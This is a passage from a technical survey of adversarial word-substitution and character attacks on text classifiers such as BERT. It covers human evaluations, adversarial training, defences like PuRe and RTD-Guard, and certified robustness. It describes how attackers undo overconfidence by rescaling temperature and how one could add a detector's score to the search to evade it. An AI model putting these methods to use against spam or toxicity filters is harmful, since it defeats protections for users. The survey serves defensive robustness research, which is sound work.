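| IGA | Evolutionary search | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | Greedy search | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Greedy search | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | Evolutionary search | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | Greedy search | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
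| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | Evolutionary search | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| Unedited texts | | 88.8% | 21.4% | |

Readers found texts edited by BAE and CLARE less suspicious than those from most of the other attacks, but labelled them only slightly better than chance. Both attacks take replacements from a masked language model, which predicts words that fit the context but may not keep the meaning. In most film reviews, "dull" fits as well as "moving", so a fluent replacement can easily reverse the verdict. Fluency checks such as perplexity won't detect the change.

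Readers thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the edited texts. Changing more words made texts look more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether readers kept the label. Readers suspected 86.8% of the edited texts they found least clear, compared with 25.5% of those they found clearest. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary reading, because the questionnaire explained computer alteration at the start and asked participants to look for it.

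Dyrmishi and colleagues also conclude that grammatical errors don't make a text look altered, but they may have reversed the meaning of the answers in their table. The questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, yet the paper treats "yes" as meaning that the text had errors. Readers suspected that 44.6% of the texts listed under "yes" had been altered, compared with 73.0% of those under "no". If the columns show answers to the printed question, ungrammatical texts looked more suspicious, as one would expect. The results for individual attacks also suggest a reversal. CLARE has the highest reported rate of errors when readers saw its texts alone (53.8%) but the lowest rate of added errors when they could compare the originals (16.4%), while BERT-Attack has the lowest rate in the first case and the highest in the second.

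### Why TextFooler fails one test and passes the other

When Morris and colleagues asked readers in 2020 whether TextFooler's edits kept the meaning, it scored 3.28 out of 5, well short of the pass mark. In 2023, Dyrmishi and colleagues asked readers to label the edited texts, and they gave the original label 85.9% of the time, close to the rate for unedited reviews. When the same researchers asked about meaning, TextFooler scored 2.47 out of 4. Both meaning scores are near the middle of their scales.

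A sentiment label depends on only part of what a review says. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "clever bits" to "clever smithereens" in a film review. The new phrase doesn't mean what the critic wrote, but the review's verdict is still mixed, so a classifier that labels the edited review differently has made a mistake.

Measuring a classifier's errors only requires that the edits preserve each text's correct label. Preserving the full meaning is a stricter requirement, which matters when an attacker needs to keep the details, for example to spread a particular false claim. The success rates below 20% for TFAdjusted therefore apply to an attacker who must keep nearly everything the text says. An attacker who only needs a review to stay negative can change more of the text.

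### What is known about gradient-guided edits

Most of the attacks in these two studies work without gradients. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out HotFlip because it was incompatible with recent BERT-based models. There is much less evidence on gradient-guided edits, and it comes mainly from the researchers who designed the attacks.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip's character edits on 600 news items that their classifier labelled correctly. They edited half of the items so that the classifier mislabelled them, and at least three crowd workers labelled each item. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unedited items and 85.71% on the edited ones. Such a small difference hardly affects HotFlip's 98% success rate. Readers can usually work out a misspelled word, and a news item has many other words that reveal its topic. The test did not cover HotFlip's word swaps.

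TextGrad did much worse. Hou and colleagues took 100 film reviews on which both TextGrad and BAE had fooled the classifier, and asked four people to label both edited versions as positive or negative. On average, the annotators gave the original label to 43.5% of TextGrad's texts and 39.75% of BAE's, both below the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels.

Multiplying TextGrad's success rate of 93.5% by 43.5% gives a valid success rate of about 41%. This figure is rough, since Hou and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and report no results for unedited reviews. But it fits what the larger survey found for BAE, which, like TextGrad, takes its replacements from a masked language model. TextGrad removes listed antonyms, but a word can reverse the tone of a review without being an antonym of the word it replaces.

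Guo and colleagues evaluated GBDA mainly with automatic scores. In the preprint, they measured meaning only by the similarity of sentence vectors. They report in the abstract of the conference version that the edits matched earlier attacks in imperceptibility "as per automated and human evaluation". Matching those attacks is weak evidence that the edits keep the meaning, because readers rated TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack poorly.

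Later gradient-guided attacks also build automatic checks into the search. *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced T-PGD, which shifts a text's embeddings by gradient steps and uses a masked language model to turn the result back into words. T-PGD accepts an edited text only if its sentence vector is close enough to the original's and no word has been replaced by a listed antonym. The antonym check is there because words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts, so they often have similar vectors. For the same reason, a high similarity score is weak evidence that an edit has kept the label.

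### Do the labels still hold in GBDA's examples?

Guo and colleagues show five examples of edits GBDA made with the fluency penalty on. Three come from MNLI, where "entailment" means that the second statement follows from the first, and two are news items. The preprint gives no human labels for these examples, so the last column below is a judgement from reading the texts.

| Edit | Classifier's answer | Does the original label still hold? |
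|---|---|---|
| "no assigned value" → "varying assigned value" | Contradiction → entailment | Probably not |
| "loops of worry" → "loops of hell" | Entailment → neutral | Debatable |
| "desert camel" → "desert animal" | Contradiction → entailment | Debatable, but entailment looks wrong |
| "personal computers" → "personal consumers", "PC Market" → "PC Index" | Science → Business | Probably not |
| "Turkey" → "Barcelona", "European Commission" → "eurozone Union" | World → Business | Probably |

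In the first example, one statement says that pesticide concentrations should not exceed official water quality values where these exist. The other originally said that there was "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration in water. The word "no" made the two statements clash. Replacing it with "varying" makes the second statement compatible with the first, and arguably a consequence of it. The classifier's new answer is therefore at least as reasonable as the label counted as correct in the attack.

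The news item about computers was a market forecast, so it was already borderline between science and business. The edit removed its clearest reference to technology, and Business is now a sensible answer. The edit to the item about Turkey changed the facts, but talks about joining the European Union are still world news, so Business still looks like a mistake.

Five printed examples are too few to show how often GBDA's edits change the correct label, but they do show that a similarity score helps little when one word decides the answer. Replacing "no", one of 11 words in its sentence, leaves most of what a sentence encoder compares unchanged. The risk of changing the correct label is probably lower in topic classification, where the evidence for a label is usually spread over the whole text.

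### How AdvGLUE filtered its examples

The largest human check of attacks was part of building AdvGLUE, a ready-made robustness test. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran a range of attacks on five tasks (sentiment, duplicate questions and three kinds of inference) from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, then filtered the results in two stages.

In the first stage, which was automatic, an edited text had to fool BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of RoBERTa models, the three models used to build the test. Attacks on individual words could change at most 15% of a text's words. For attacks that restructured sentences, the researchers kept the texts most similar to the originals.

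In the second stage, five crowd workers labelled each remaining text. Workers first had to label at least 85% of 20 unedited practice examples correctly. A text passed if at least four of the five gave it its original label.

Only about 10% of the generated texts passed both the automatic filter and the human check. The paper's own breakdown doesn't support the abstract's claim that around 90% of adversarial examples change the meaning or mislead human annotators. The automatic filter removed 60% to 80% of the texts because they failed to fool the other models or changed too many words, and a text that fools only one model may still keep its meaning. Of the texts that people read, about 30% to 40% failed because the workers disagreed, and another 20% to 30% because the workers agreed on a different label. The remaining 30% to 50% passed the human check, so at least half of the texts people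 read had a changed or uncertain label.

Some attacks produced much clearer texts than others. Wang and colleagues measured agreement among the workers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The values below are from before the final filtering.

| Attack | Sentiment | MNLI | Duplicate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (typos) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
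| TextFooler (synonyms) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| BERT-Attack (masked language model) | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| CompAttack (white-box, mixed edits) | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

Readers agreed with each other much more about texts with typos than about texts with word swaps, which fits HotFlip's results. CompAttack optimises its edits with full access to the model, but its texts were about as ambiguous to readers as those from attacks that can only query the model. The type of edit seems to matter more for clarity than the method used to find it.

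The test set has 4,978 texts, about 1,760 of which did not go through this filtering. Some of those came from existing collections that people had written or designed, and others added distractions, such as random web addresses, that the researchers believed would not change the label. The filtering makes AdvGLUE's labels much more reliable than the labels on unfiltered attack output. But every text that passed the automatic stage had fooled three models, so a low score on AdvGLUE doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed on ordinary texts.

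### Language models as judges

Human checks are slow and can be expensive. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per rating and collected ten ratings per text, so paying workers to check 1,000 edited texts would cost $600. Recent attack papers often use a language model instead. The LBA paper used GPT-4o to grade the edited texts, and Bethany and colleagues required each rewritten claim to pass a GPT-4o check. Without a human check of the same claims, we don't know how often people would agree with GPT-4o's approvals.

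A fair test of such a judge would give the same edited texts to the model and to several people, then compare the model's agreement with the people to the people's agreement with each other. The kappa values from AdvGLUE suggest that people would agree little on word swaps, so the model would have a low standard to meet. The judge should also decide which label the edited text deserves, rather than how similar it is to the original, because the score depends on the label.

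If the judge misses changes in the correct label, the classifier looks less robust than it is. If the same edit misleads both the judge and the classifier, the judge will wrongly classify the correct label as changed and reject a valid attack, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. The second error is a real possibility because edits made against one model often work on others.

### Do the edits have to go unnoticed?

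Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that an edited text must look natural as well as keep its label, because people who write fake news or phishing emails need to convince human readers. Their example is a fake news story that got past a detector but that few readers would believe, because the edits introduced names such as "Donald Hobo".

Many attackers need people to understand a message but don't mind if they notice the tampering. Yangyi Chen and colleagues questioned the requirement that edits go unnoticed in a 2022 paper, *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* A spammer loses nothing if a reader sees that "free" has a digit in it, as long as the offer is clear. Someone who misspells an insult to get it past a toxicity filter wants the target to recognise it. By the time anyone notices the odd spelling, the filter has already let the message through. The spam that Lowd and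 Meek padded with innocent words would also have looked strange, but it still reached inboxes.

The two sides have different attackers in mind. An email that pretends to come from a bank has to look professional, so it will fool fewer people if it contains clumsy synonyms. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the attacker, and say they don't mean to label existing attacks "worse than claimed".

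The choice makes a large difference to the score. Readers gave the original label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, and an attacker who doesn't care about being noticed could use nearly all of those. But readers also judged 61.5% of its texts to be computer-altered. If looking altered and losing the label are unrelated, only about a third of the texts both keep the label and pass as human writing. If TextFooler fools a classifier 80% of the time, its valid success rate would then be about 69% for an attacker who doesn't care about being noticed and 26% for one who must also avoid suspicion.

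## Experiments on training models to resist the edits

Adversarial training means attacking a classifier during its training and teaching it the right answers to the edited texts. The developer generates adversarial examples against the current parameters, gives each one the label of the text it came from, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on them. The aim is to find parameters θ that solve

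$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in A(x)} J(x', y; \theta) \Big] ,$$

where A(x) is the set of allowed edits of the text x, J is the loss and 𝔼 is the average over the training texts. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem. The outer minimum is ordinary training, but on the worst version of each text instead of the original.

The attack must be repeated throughout training because edits that fooled the model earlier may no longer work. A full search for every text would make training far too slow, so developers use a faster, weaker attack. They can use less computation by attacking a finished model once, adding the edited texts to the training data, and training again.

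### Noise in the embeddings

Many methods avoid searching for real edits altogether. They add noise to the text's embeddings, where gradient steps are easy. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, replaced the inner maximum with one over a noise vector δ of limited length:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} J(X + \delta, y; \theta) \Big] .$$

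Here X stands for the embeddings of the whole text. FreeLB starts the noise at a random value and takes a few PGD steps that raise the loss, keeping the noise within the limit ε. Each backward pass gives both the next noise step and a gradient for the parameters. FreeLB averages these parameter gradients and makes one update at the end.

Zhu and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary texts, not security, and FreeLB raised BERT's overall score on the GLUE tests from 78.3 to 79.4. They also call their noise "strictly stronger" than an adversary who edits text, because it can move embeddings to places where no word lies. That would follow only if the noise could also reach every word the adversary might use, and they keep it too small for that. In the toy example used earlier for HotFlip, the embeddings of "good" (0.4, 0.4) and "decent" (0.6, 0.2) are 0.28 apart, so training with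 noise of up to 0.1 around "good" doesn't prepare the classifier for a swap to "decent".

With a larger limit, noise that reaches the synonyms of "good" may also reach "bad", since antonyms often have similar vectors, and the classifier would learn to treat the two words alike. A method called ASCC addresses this by allowing only blends of a word's embedding with those of its synonyms.

Developers still use FreeLB, though some avoid it because of the computation it requires. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on logical reasoning, used it on a smaller model, where it scored the same as a method that needs less computation. The team left it out when training their larger model.

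### Training on HotFlip's edits

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared training their news classifier on real edits with training it on embedding noise. During training they used a one-shot attack that flipped 20% of the characters, a share they chose by accuracy on held-out data. They then attacked each trained model with the full beam search.

| Training | Error on unedited texts | HotFlip's success rate |
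|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise in the character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip's edits | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Random changes hardly helped, so the benefit came from choosing the flips with the gradient. Training on HotFlip's edits also protected the model much better than embedding noise did. The attack's success rate was still 69%, which leaves only about 28% of all test items correctly classified after an attack, compared with under 2% for the standard model. Ebrahimi and colleagues call the remaining error unacceptable and attribute it mainly to the difference between the quick attack used in training and the beam search used in the test.

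They left insertions and deletions out of both training and testing because these take longer to generate, so the 69% measures resistance only to flips.

The drop in error on unedited texts is about 47 of the 7,600 test items. Chance could account for much of that, so the drop is weak evidence that the training improved ordinary accuracy, though it does suggest that the training didn't reduce it.

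### Training on TextGrad's edits

Hou and colleagues trained BERT to classify the film reviews in SST-2 as positive or negative, using TextGrad to edit the training texts. TextGrad took five steps from a single start during training, while the test used the full attack with restarts. They also combined TextGrad with TRADES, a training objective that balances accuracy on unedited texts against stability under attack. The table shows accuracy before and after each attack.

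| Training | No attack | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| FreeLB | 93.5% | 7.3% | 26.2% | 14.7% | 18.8% |
| TextFooler's edits | 88.2% | 16.0% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| TextGrad's edits | 80.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% |
| TextGrad's edits with TRADES | 81.5% | 55.9% | 35.5% | 32.0% | 39.4% |

Training on real edits again improved robustness more than training on noise. Training on TextGrad's edits raised the classifier's accuracy under TextGrad's attack from 6.0% to 50.6%, while the noise-based FreeLB added about one point. But training on the edits almost tripled the classifier's error rate on unedited reviews, from 6.9% to 19.6%.

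Hou and colleagues consider the gain much more significant than the loss. Whether a developer should agree depends on what share of texts attackers have edited. If all errors are equally harmful, the TextGrad-trained model is better overall only when more than about 22% of incoming reviews are TextGrad attacks, or about 46% if the attacker uses BERT-Attack. Few services face attacks at that rate, although a missed attack can do much more harm than an ordinary error.

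### Why only one study found a cost

The type of edit probably explains much of the difference. Adversarial training gives every edited text its original label, which is correct only if that label still fits the text after the edit. HotFlip's misspellings hardly affected readers' labels, but readers gave the original label to fewer than half of TextGrad's edited reviews. If the edits used in training were similar, many of them taught the classifier to call a review positive after the edit had made its wording negative.

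The results for the model trained on TextFooler's edits fit this explanation. Readers kept the original label much more often for TextFooler's edits than for TextGrad's, and training on them lowered accuracy on unedited reviews by 5 points, compared with 12.7 for TextGrad's. Both results come from the same dataset and type of model.

If wrong labels are the cause, they also inflate the measured benefit. A classifier that has learned to ignore the words that decide a review's sentiment will keep its answer when an attacker changes those words, and the test counts this as robustness. Some of the 50.6% may therefore be answers that a reader would call wrong.

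The two experiments also differ in their tasks and attacks. The label of a short review depends more on single words than the topic of a news item does. HotFlip's training attack was weaker than TextGrad's and may have disturbed the model less. Ebrahimi and colleagues showed readers the edits from their test attack, not the heavier ones from training, so it is unclear whether the training edits preserved the labels. Training on edits that readers have approved would show how much of TextGrad's loss of accuracy comes from wrong labels.

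### Attacks that the training did not include

Training on one attack gives much less protection against others. The model trained on TextFooler's edits kept 49.7% accuracy under TextFooler, but only 16.0% to 20.8% under the other three attacks. The model trained on TextGrad's edits did worst under BERT-Attack, even though TextGrad is the stronger attack against standard BERT. An attacker who can choose among the four would leave the TextGrad-trained model with at most 27.6% accuracy, which is a better guide to its robustness than the 50.6%.

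Character edits show the same pattern. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on short film reviews edited by DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words. Accuracy rose from 20.1% to 37.4% under DeepWordBug, but by only 3 to 6 points under three word-swap attacks.

Hou and colleagues also ran TextGrad against six BERT models hardened with methods other than TextGrad. Two of these methods, adversarial data augmentation (ADA) and MixADA, add edited texts to the training data. MixADA also blends the model's internal representations of different texts. The other four methods add noise to the embeddings. RTE is a set of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. The figures are attack success rates, so lower ones mean a more robust model.

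| Training | TextGrad, SST-2 | HotFlip, SST-2 | GBDA, SST-2 | TextGrad, RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.5% | 56.1% | 85.7% | 71.9% |
| ADA | 93.8% | 47.1% | 83.4% | 80.1% |
| MixADA | 93.7% | 49.3% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| PGD noise | 89.0% | 40.9% | 83.9% | 71.5% |
| FreeLB | 92.2% | 23.8% | 67.4% | 78.1% |
| InfoBERT | 93.0% | 48.8% | 83.5% | 82.6% |
| ASCC | 92.0% | 61.6% | 27.7% | 67.5% |

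On SST-2, the best of the six training methods reduced TextGrad's success rate by less than five percentage points. On RTE, four of the hardened models were easier to attack than the model with standard training.

Hou and colleagues removed the limit on noise for PGD and FreeLB, so the limit cannot explain these failures. But the noise still came from only a few small steps and did not have to correspond to words.

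TextGrad found adversarial examples for more than nine in ten of the reviews that the FreeLB and ASCC models had each classified correctly. Testing FreeLB only with HotFlip would have suggested that it more than halved the attacker's success, and testing ASCC only with GBDA would have suggested a drop of two-thirds. Each defence had made one kind of search fail more often without removing the errors.

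### Robustness that disappears when the attacker adapts

Raina and colleagues found that this can happen by accident when a classifier is almost 100% confident in every prediction. Many attacks try an edit and check whether the classifier's confidence falls. If it barely moves, the attacker cannot tell a good edit from a useless one.

They demonstrated this by changing the temperature T in softmax:

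$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{\exp(\phi_c / T)}{\sum_k \exp(\phi_k / T)} .$$

Suppose a two-way classifier's logit for the correct category is 2 higher than the other, and an edit cuts that lead to 1.5. At T = 1, confidence falls from 88% to 82%, so the attacker can tell that the edit helped. At T = 0.1, it falls only from about 99.9999998% to about 99.99997%. The gradient of the usual loss also shrinks almost to zero, because it is proportional to one minus the confidence. But dividing every logit by T doesn't change which is highest, so the classifier gives every text the same label as before, and every adversarial example still works.

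An attacker can undo the effect in three steps:

1. Choose a temperature that makes the confidences realistic again, by minimising the average loss on some labelled, unedited texts.
2. Run the attack on the rescaled outputs.
3. Submit the resulting texts to the original classifier.

The table shows what this did to DeBERTa's accuracy on the film reviews. PWWS, like TextFooler, swaps words for synonyms.

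| Model | PWWS, as published | PWWS, after rescaling | TextFooler, as published | TextFooler, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.4% | | 17.8% | |
| Standard, made overconfident | 59.3% | 20.5% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| DDi adversarial training | 61.1% | 23.1% | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| PGD noise, normalised gradients | 64.5% | 25.2% | 58.0% | 17.7% |

The overconfident model seemed about three times as robust as the standard one, but all of that gain vanished. DDi, an adversarial training method that had shown promising results on images, is a more worrying case because nobody had intended it to make models overconfident. One of its steps rescales the gradients to a fixed length during training, and this alone pushed the model's average confidence to 99.97%. Adding the same step to ordinary training or to PGD noise had a similar effect.

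A model with very low confidence can also mislead an attacker, and the first step above does not always find the right temperature for such a model. When a model's confidences were all close to 50%, rescaling left its accuracy under DeepWordBug almost unchanged, at 31.5%. Raina and colleagues then searched directly for the temperature at which the attack lowered accuracy the most, and accuracy fell to 22.0%. This search takes much longer, and against an online service it would require many suspicious-looking queries. Transferring edits from the standard model to the DDi model also lowered the DDi model's accuracy, but less than rescaling did.

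White-box attackers can also get around overconfidence by using the margin between logits, as GBDA and TextGrad do. A lower temperature multiplies this margin by a constant instead of flattening it, so overconfidence does not readily explain why GBDA did so badly against ASCC. A more likely cause is that ASCC trains the model on blends of word embeddings, and GBDA also feeds a model such blends while it searches.

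Raising the temperature during training, however, did improve robustness. At T = 200, even large differences between logits give nearly equal confidences, so training has to push the logits much further apart to lower the loss. An edit then has to close a wider gap to change the prediction. After rescaling, accuracy under PWWS was 31.5%, compared with 21.4% for a model trained the same way at normal temperature. Accuracy on unedited reviews fell by one point. The gain was modest, but it held up against an attacker who knew about the defence, and the training needed no adversarial examples.

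### Removing the dominant direction

A defence from July 2025 alters the model's internal representations instead of its training texts. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, call it PuRe. The last layer of a transformer produces one vector per token, and these vectors tend to share a dominant direction that says little about the meaning of the text. PuRe finds this direction, v₁, for each text and subtracts it:

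$$X \leftarrow X - (X v_1) v_1^{\top} .$$

Each row of X is a token vector. If v₁ is (1, 0), for example, a token at (3, 1) moves to (0, 1). PuRe then combines the tokens into one vector for the whole text, using attention with no trainable parameters, and the developer trains the model as usual. The rationale is that attackers exploit the dominant direction, v₁, so removing it should weaken their attacks.

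With PuRe, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 without an attack fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. Its accuracy under attack rose from 6.3% to 30.4% for TextFooler, from 13.8% to 36.0% for PWWS and from 30.4% to 47.2% for TextBugger. The best of nine other defences kept 18.1% accuracy under TextFooler. On another dataset, a model with PuRe took only 1.2 times as long to train as an undefended one, compared with 2.6 times for FreeLB and 3.3 times for PGD noise.

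None of these attacks took the defence into account. Wang and colleagues ran all three with the default settings of TextAttack, a standard software library, and acknowledged that the library's methods date from before 2021. They did not report a test with rescaled confidences.

One of their own results makes an adapted test more important. PuRe estimates v₁ with a fast randomized method. Calculating v₁ exactly lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 30.4% to 24.5%, and from 17.2% to 3.9% on a set of paraphrase pairs. They suggest that the randomness makes the model's responses harder to predict. If the model draws new random numbers for every query, an attacker could average results over several queries to recover a usable signal. On the paraphrase pairs, though, the exact version was also less accurate without an attack (75.8% against 82.2%), so the randomness may also have helped training.

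PuRe did much less for Qwen2.5, a more recent kind of model that generates text. Removing one direction raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1%, and removing three raised it to 13.2%. Removing one direction did not improve accuracy under the other two attacks.

### Detecting the edits

Developers can also leave the classifier unchanged and try to catch edited texts before they reach it. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model had replaced. Word-swap attacks leave similar traces, so ELECTRA needs no further training to detect them.

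The detector marks the five tokens that look most like replacements, hides them and runs the classifier again. It then computes

$$S = \big( f(x)_c - f(x^m)_c \big)^2 ,$$

where c is the classifier's original answer, f(x)_c is its confidence in that answer, and xᵐ is the text with the five tokens hidden. If S exceeds 0.09, which means that the confidence has shifted by more than 0.3, the detector flags the text. In one example, an attack had changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item about phishing, and the classifier labelled it World with 54% confidence. With the suspicious tokens hidden, it was 96% confident in the correct label, Sci/Tech. Confidence in World had therefore fallen by at least 0.50, which gives S a value of at least 0.25.

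The tests used edits that four word-swap attacks had made to news items, film reviews and business reviews to fool BERT. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of unedited texts, RTD-Guard caught between 96.3% and 100% of the attacks, while a detector based on GPT-2's perplexity caught between 14% and 70%. RTD-Guard is also fast. It took 35 seconds to process 2,444 news items, compared with 9 seconds for the classifier alone.

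A 10% false-alarm rate is high for most services. If 100 of 10,000 incoming texts are attacks, the detector will catch nearly all of them but also flag 990 ordinary texts, so about one flag in eleven will be correct. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. The tests also left out misspellings, on the grounds that spell-checkers can often remove them.

The attacks used no information about the detector. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) argues for applying the cryptographers' rule to such defences. An attacker who knew about this one could download ELECTRA and add its suspicion score to the search as a penalty, as GBDA does with awkward wording. They could also exploit the detector's reliance on fragile attacks. Most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so hiding a few words is enough to change it back. If an attacker kept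 editing until the classifier was confident in the wrong answer, and spread the evidence over more than five words, hiding a few words would probably cause a much smaller shift.

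## Mathematical guarantees against word substitution

Researchers tested the defences in the previous section by attacking them, so a better attack could lower every one of those scores. A certificate rules this out for a given text, because it is a proof about every version that the stated edits can produce, including those no attacker has tried. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. The accuracy a model would keep against the best possible attack lies between two figures that researchers can measure, provided both use the same set of edits:

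$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{after-attack accuracy} .$$

A text without a certificate may still be safe, because the method of proof may be too crude to show it.

Running the classifier on every version of a text would also be a proof, but even short texts have too many versions. If each of 20 words can be kept or replaced with one of four substitutes, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible texts. A classifier that handles 1,000 texts a second would need about 3,000 years to check them. Film reviews are much longer, and *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 10³¹ versions per IMDB review under its list of substitutes.

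### Interval bounds

Robustness to word substitution is easy to prove for a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier adds up a contribution from each word and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. The words of a three-word review contribute 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3, for a total of 1.4. The most damaging substitutes the attacker may use contribute 0.4, 0.3 and −0.6, for a total of 0.1. No other allowed combination gives a lower total, so the label is always positive. The proof requires finding only the worst option for each word, which means comparing 100 numbers for 20 words with five options each.

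In a neural network, the worst substitute for one word depends on the other words, so this shortcut fails. Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. Jia and colleagues start by drawing a box around the embeddings of each word and its substitutes, which runs from the lowest to the highest value of each coordinate. They then work out what range each layer can produce. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights w and adds a constant b, the highest possible output is

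$$u_{\text{out}} = \sum_{j:\, w_j \ge 0} w_j u_j + \sum_{j:\, w_j < 0} w_j l_j + b ,$$

where lⱼ and uⱼ are the ends of the range for input j. The lowest output swaps the two ends. A function that only ever rises, such as the common ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), can be applied to each end separately. When two ranges are multiplied, the extremes are among the four products of their ends. If the correct category still wins at the unfavourable end of the final range, the text has a certificate.

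These ranges are safe but often too wide. In the toy example used earlier, "good" had the embedding (0.4, 0.4) and "decent" had (0.6, 0.2). The two coordinates add up to 0.8 for both words, but the box also contains (0.4, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), which belong to no word. The bound for the sum therefore runs from 0.6 to 1.0. Later layers widen the ranges further because the method treats their inputs as independent. If two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the width grows exponentially with depth, and the bounds are too loose to use on BERT.

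Even in small networks, the bounds prove almost nothing after ordinary training. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their models to keep them tight, by minimising

$$(1-\kappa)\, J + \kappa\, u_{\text{final}} ,$$

where J is the usual loss, u_final is the upper bound on the loss over all permitted substitutions, and κ sets the balance. They started with small boxes and enlarged them during training, since using full-size boxes from the start cost five points of certified accuracy. They also let the model reshape the word vectors before drawing the boxes. Without that step, no CNN (convolutional network) got above 52.2% certified accuracy.

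The table shows results on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The attack is GeneticAttack, the evolutionary search from the section on human studies. An LSTM is a kind of recurrent network.

| Model and training | After-attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, standard | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| CNN, random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| CNN, interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Averaged word vectors, interval bounds | 70.5% | 68.9% |
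| LSTM, interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |

The true robust accuracy of the CNN trained with interval bounds is between 74.2% and 75.0%, so a better attack could lower the measured accuracy by less than a point. For the CNN trained on random substitutions, the range is 0.3% to 35.2%. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours.

Training the model for the guarantee reduced its accuracy on unedited reviews from 89% to 81%. The model reached only 86% on its own training texts, and making it larger didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help.

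### Votes over random variants

Randomised smoothing needs only the model's answers, so it also works for BERT. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes many random variants of a text by replacing each word with one from a set of up to 100 related words. It then runs the classifier on every variant and returns the most common answer.

The guarantee depends on how much these sets overlap. Suppose an attacker replaces one word with a synonym, and the two words have 90% of their related words in common. Then 90% of the random variants of the edited text could equally have come from the original, and the classifier treats them identically. At worst, the other 10% all change sides. If the attacker replaces R words with overlaps q₁ to q_R, the shared part is the product of the overlaps, so no category's share of the vote can change by more than

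$$q_X = 1 - q_1 q_2 \cdots q_R .$$

The correct category might lose this much while the runner-up gains it. The vote therefore cannot change if

$$p_y - p_B - 2 q_X > 0 ,$$

where p_y is the correct category's share on the original text and p_B is the runner-up's. For example, suppose the vote is 95% to 5%. If the attacker replaces three words with overlaps of 0.9, q_X is 0.271, and the correct category keeps a lead of at least 0.358. With six such words, q_X is 0.469, and the formula gives −0.037, so there is no certificate.

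Ye and colleagues let the attacker replace every word in a review, but the product of the overlaps need not be tiny. Many words belong to small groups of synonyms that all share the same set, so their overlap is 1 and exchanging one for another has no effect on the vote.

Computing the exact vote shares would again mean running the classifier on every variant. The researchers estimate them from n = 5,000 random variants and certify a text only if the estimated lead exceeds

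$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta) + \ln |\mathcal{Y}|}{2n}} ,$$

where |𝒴| is the number of categories and δ is the accepted risk of error. With two categories and δ = 1%, the threshold is 0.046. The result is a statistical guarantee. A text that fails the true condition has at most a 1% chance of getting a certificate by luck.

Certifying a text this way is also slow. The news classifier in the RTD-Guard tests handled about 270 items a second, so 5,000 runs would take about 18 seconds per text. The certificate applies only to the vote, not to the original classifier, so the developer has to keep using the vote once the system is in use, although a prediction without a certificate may need fewer runs.

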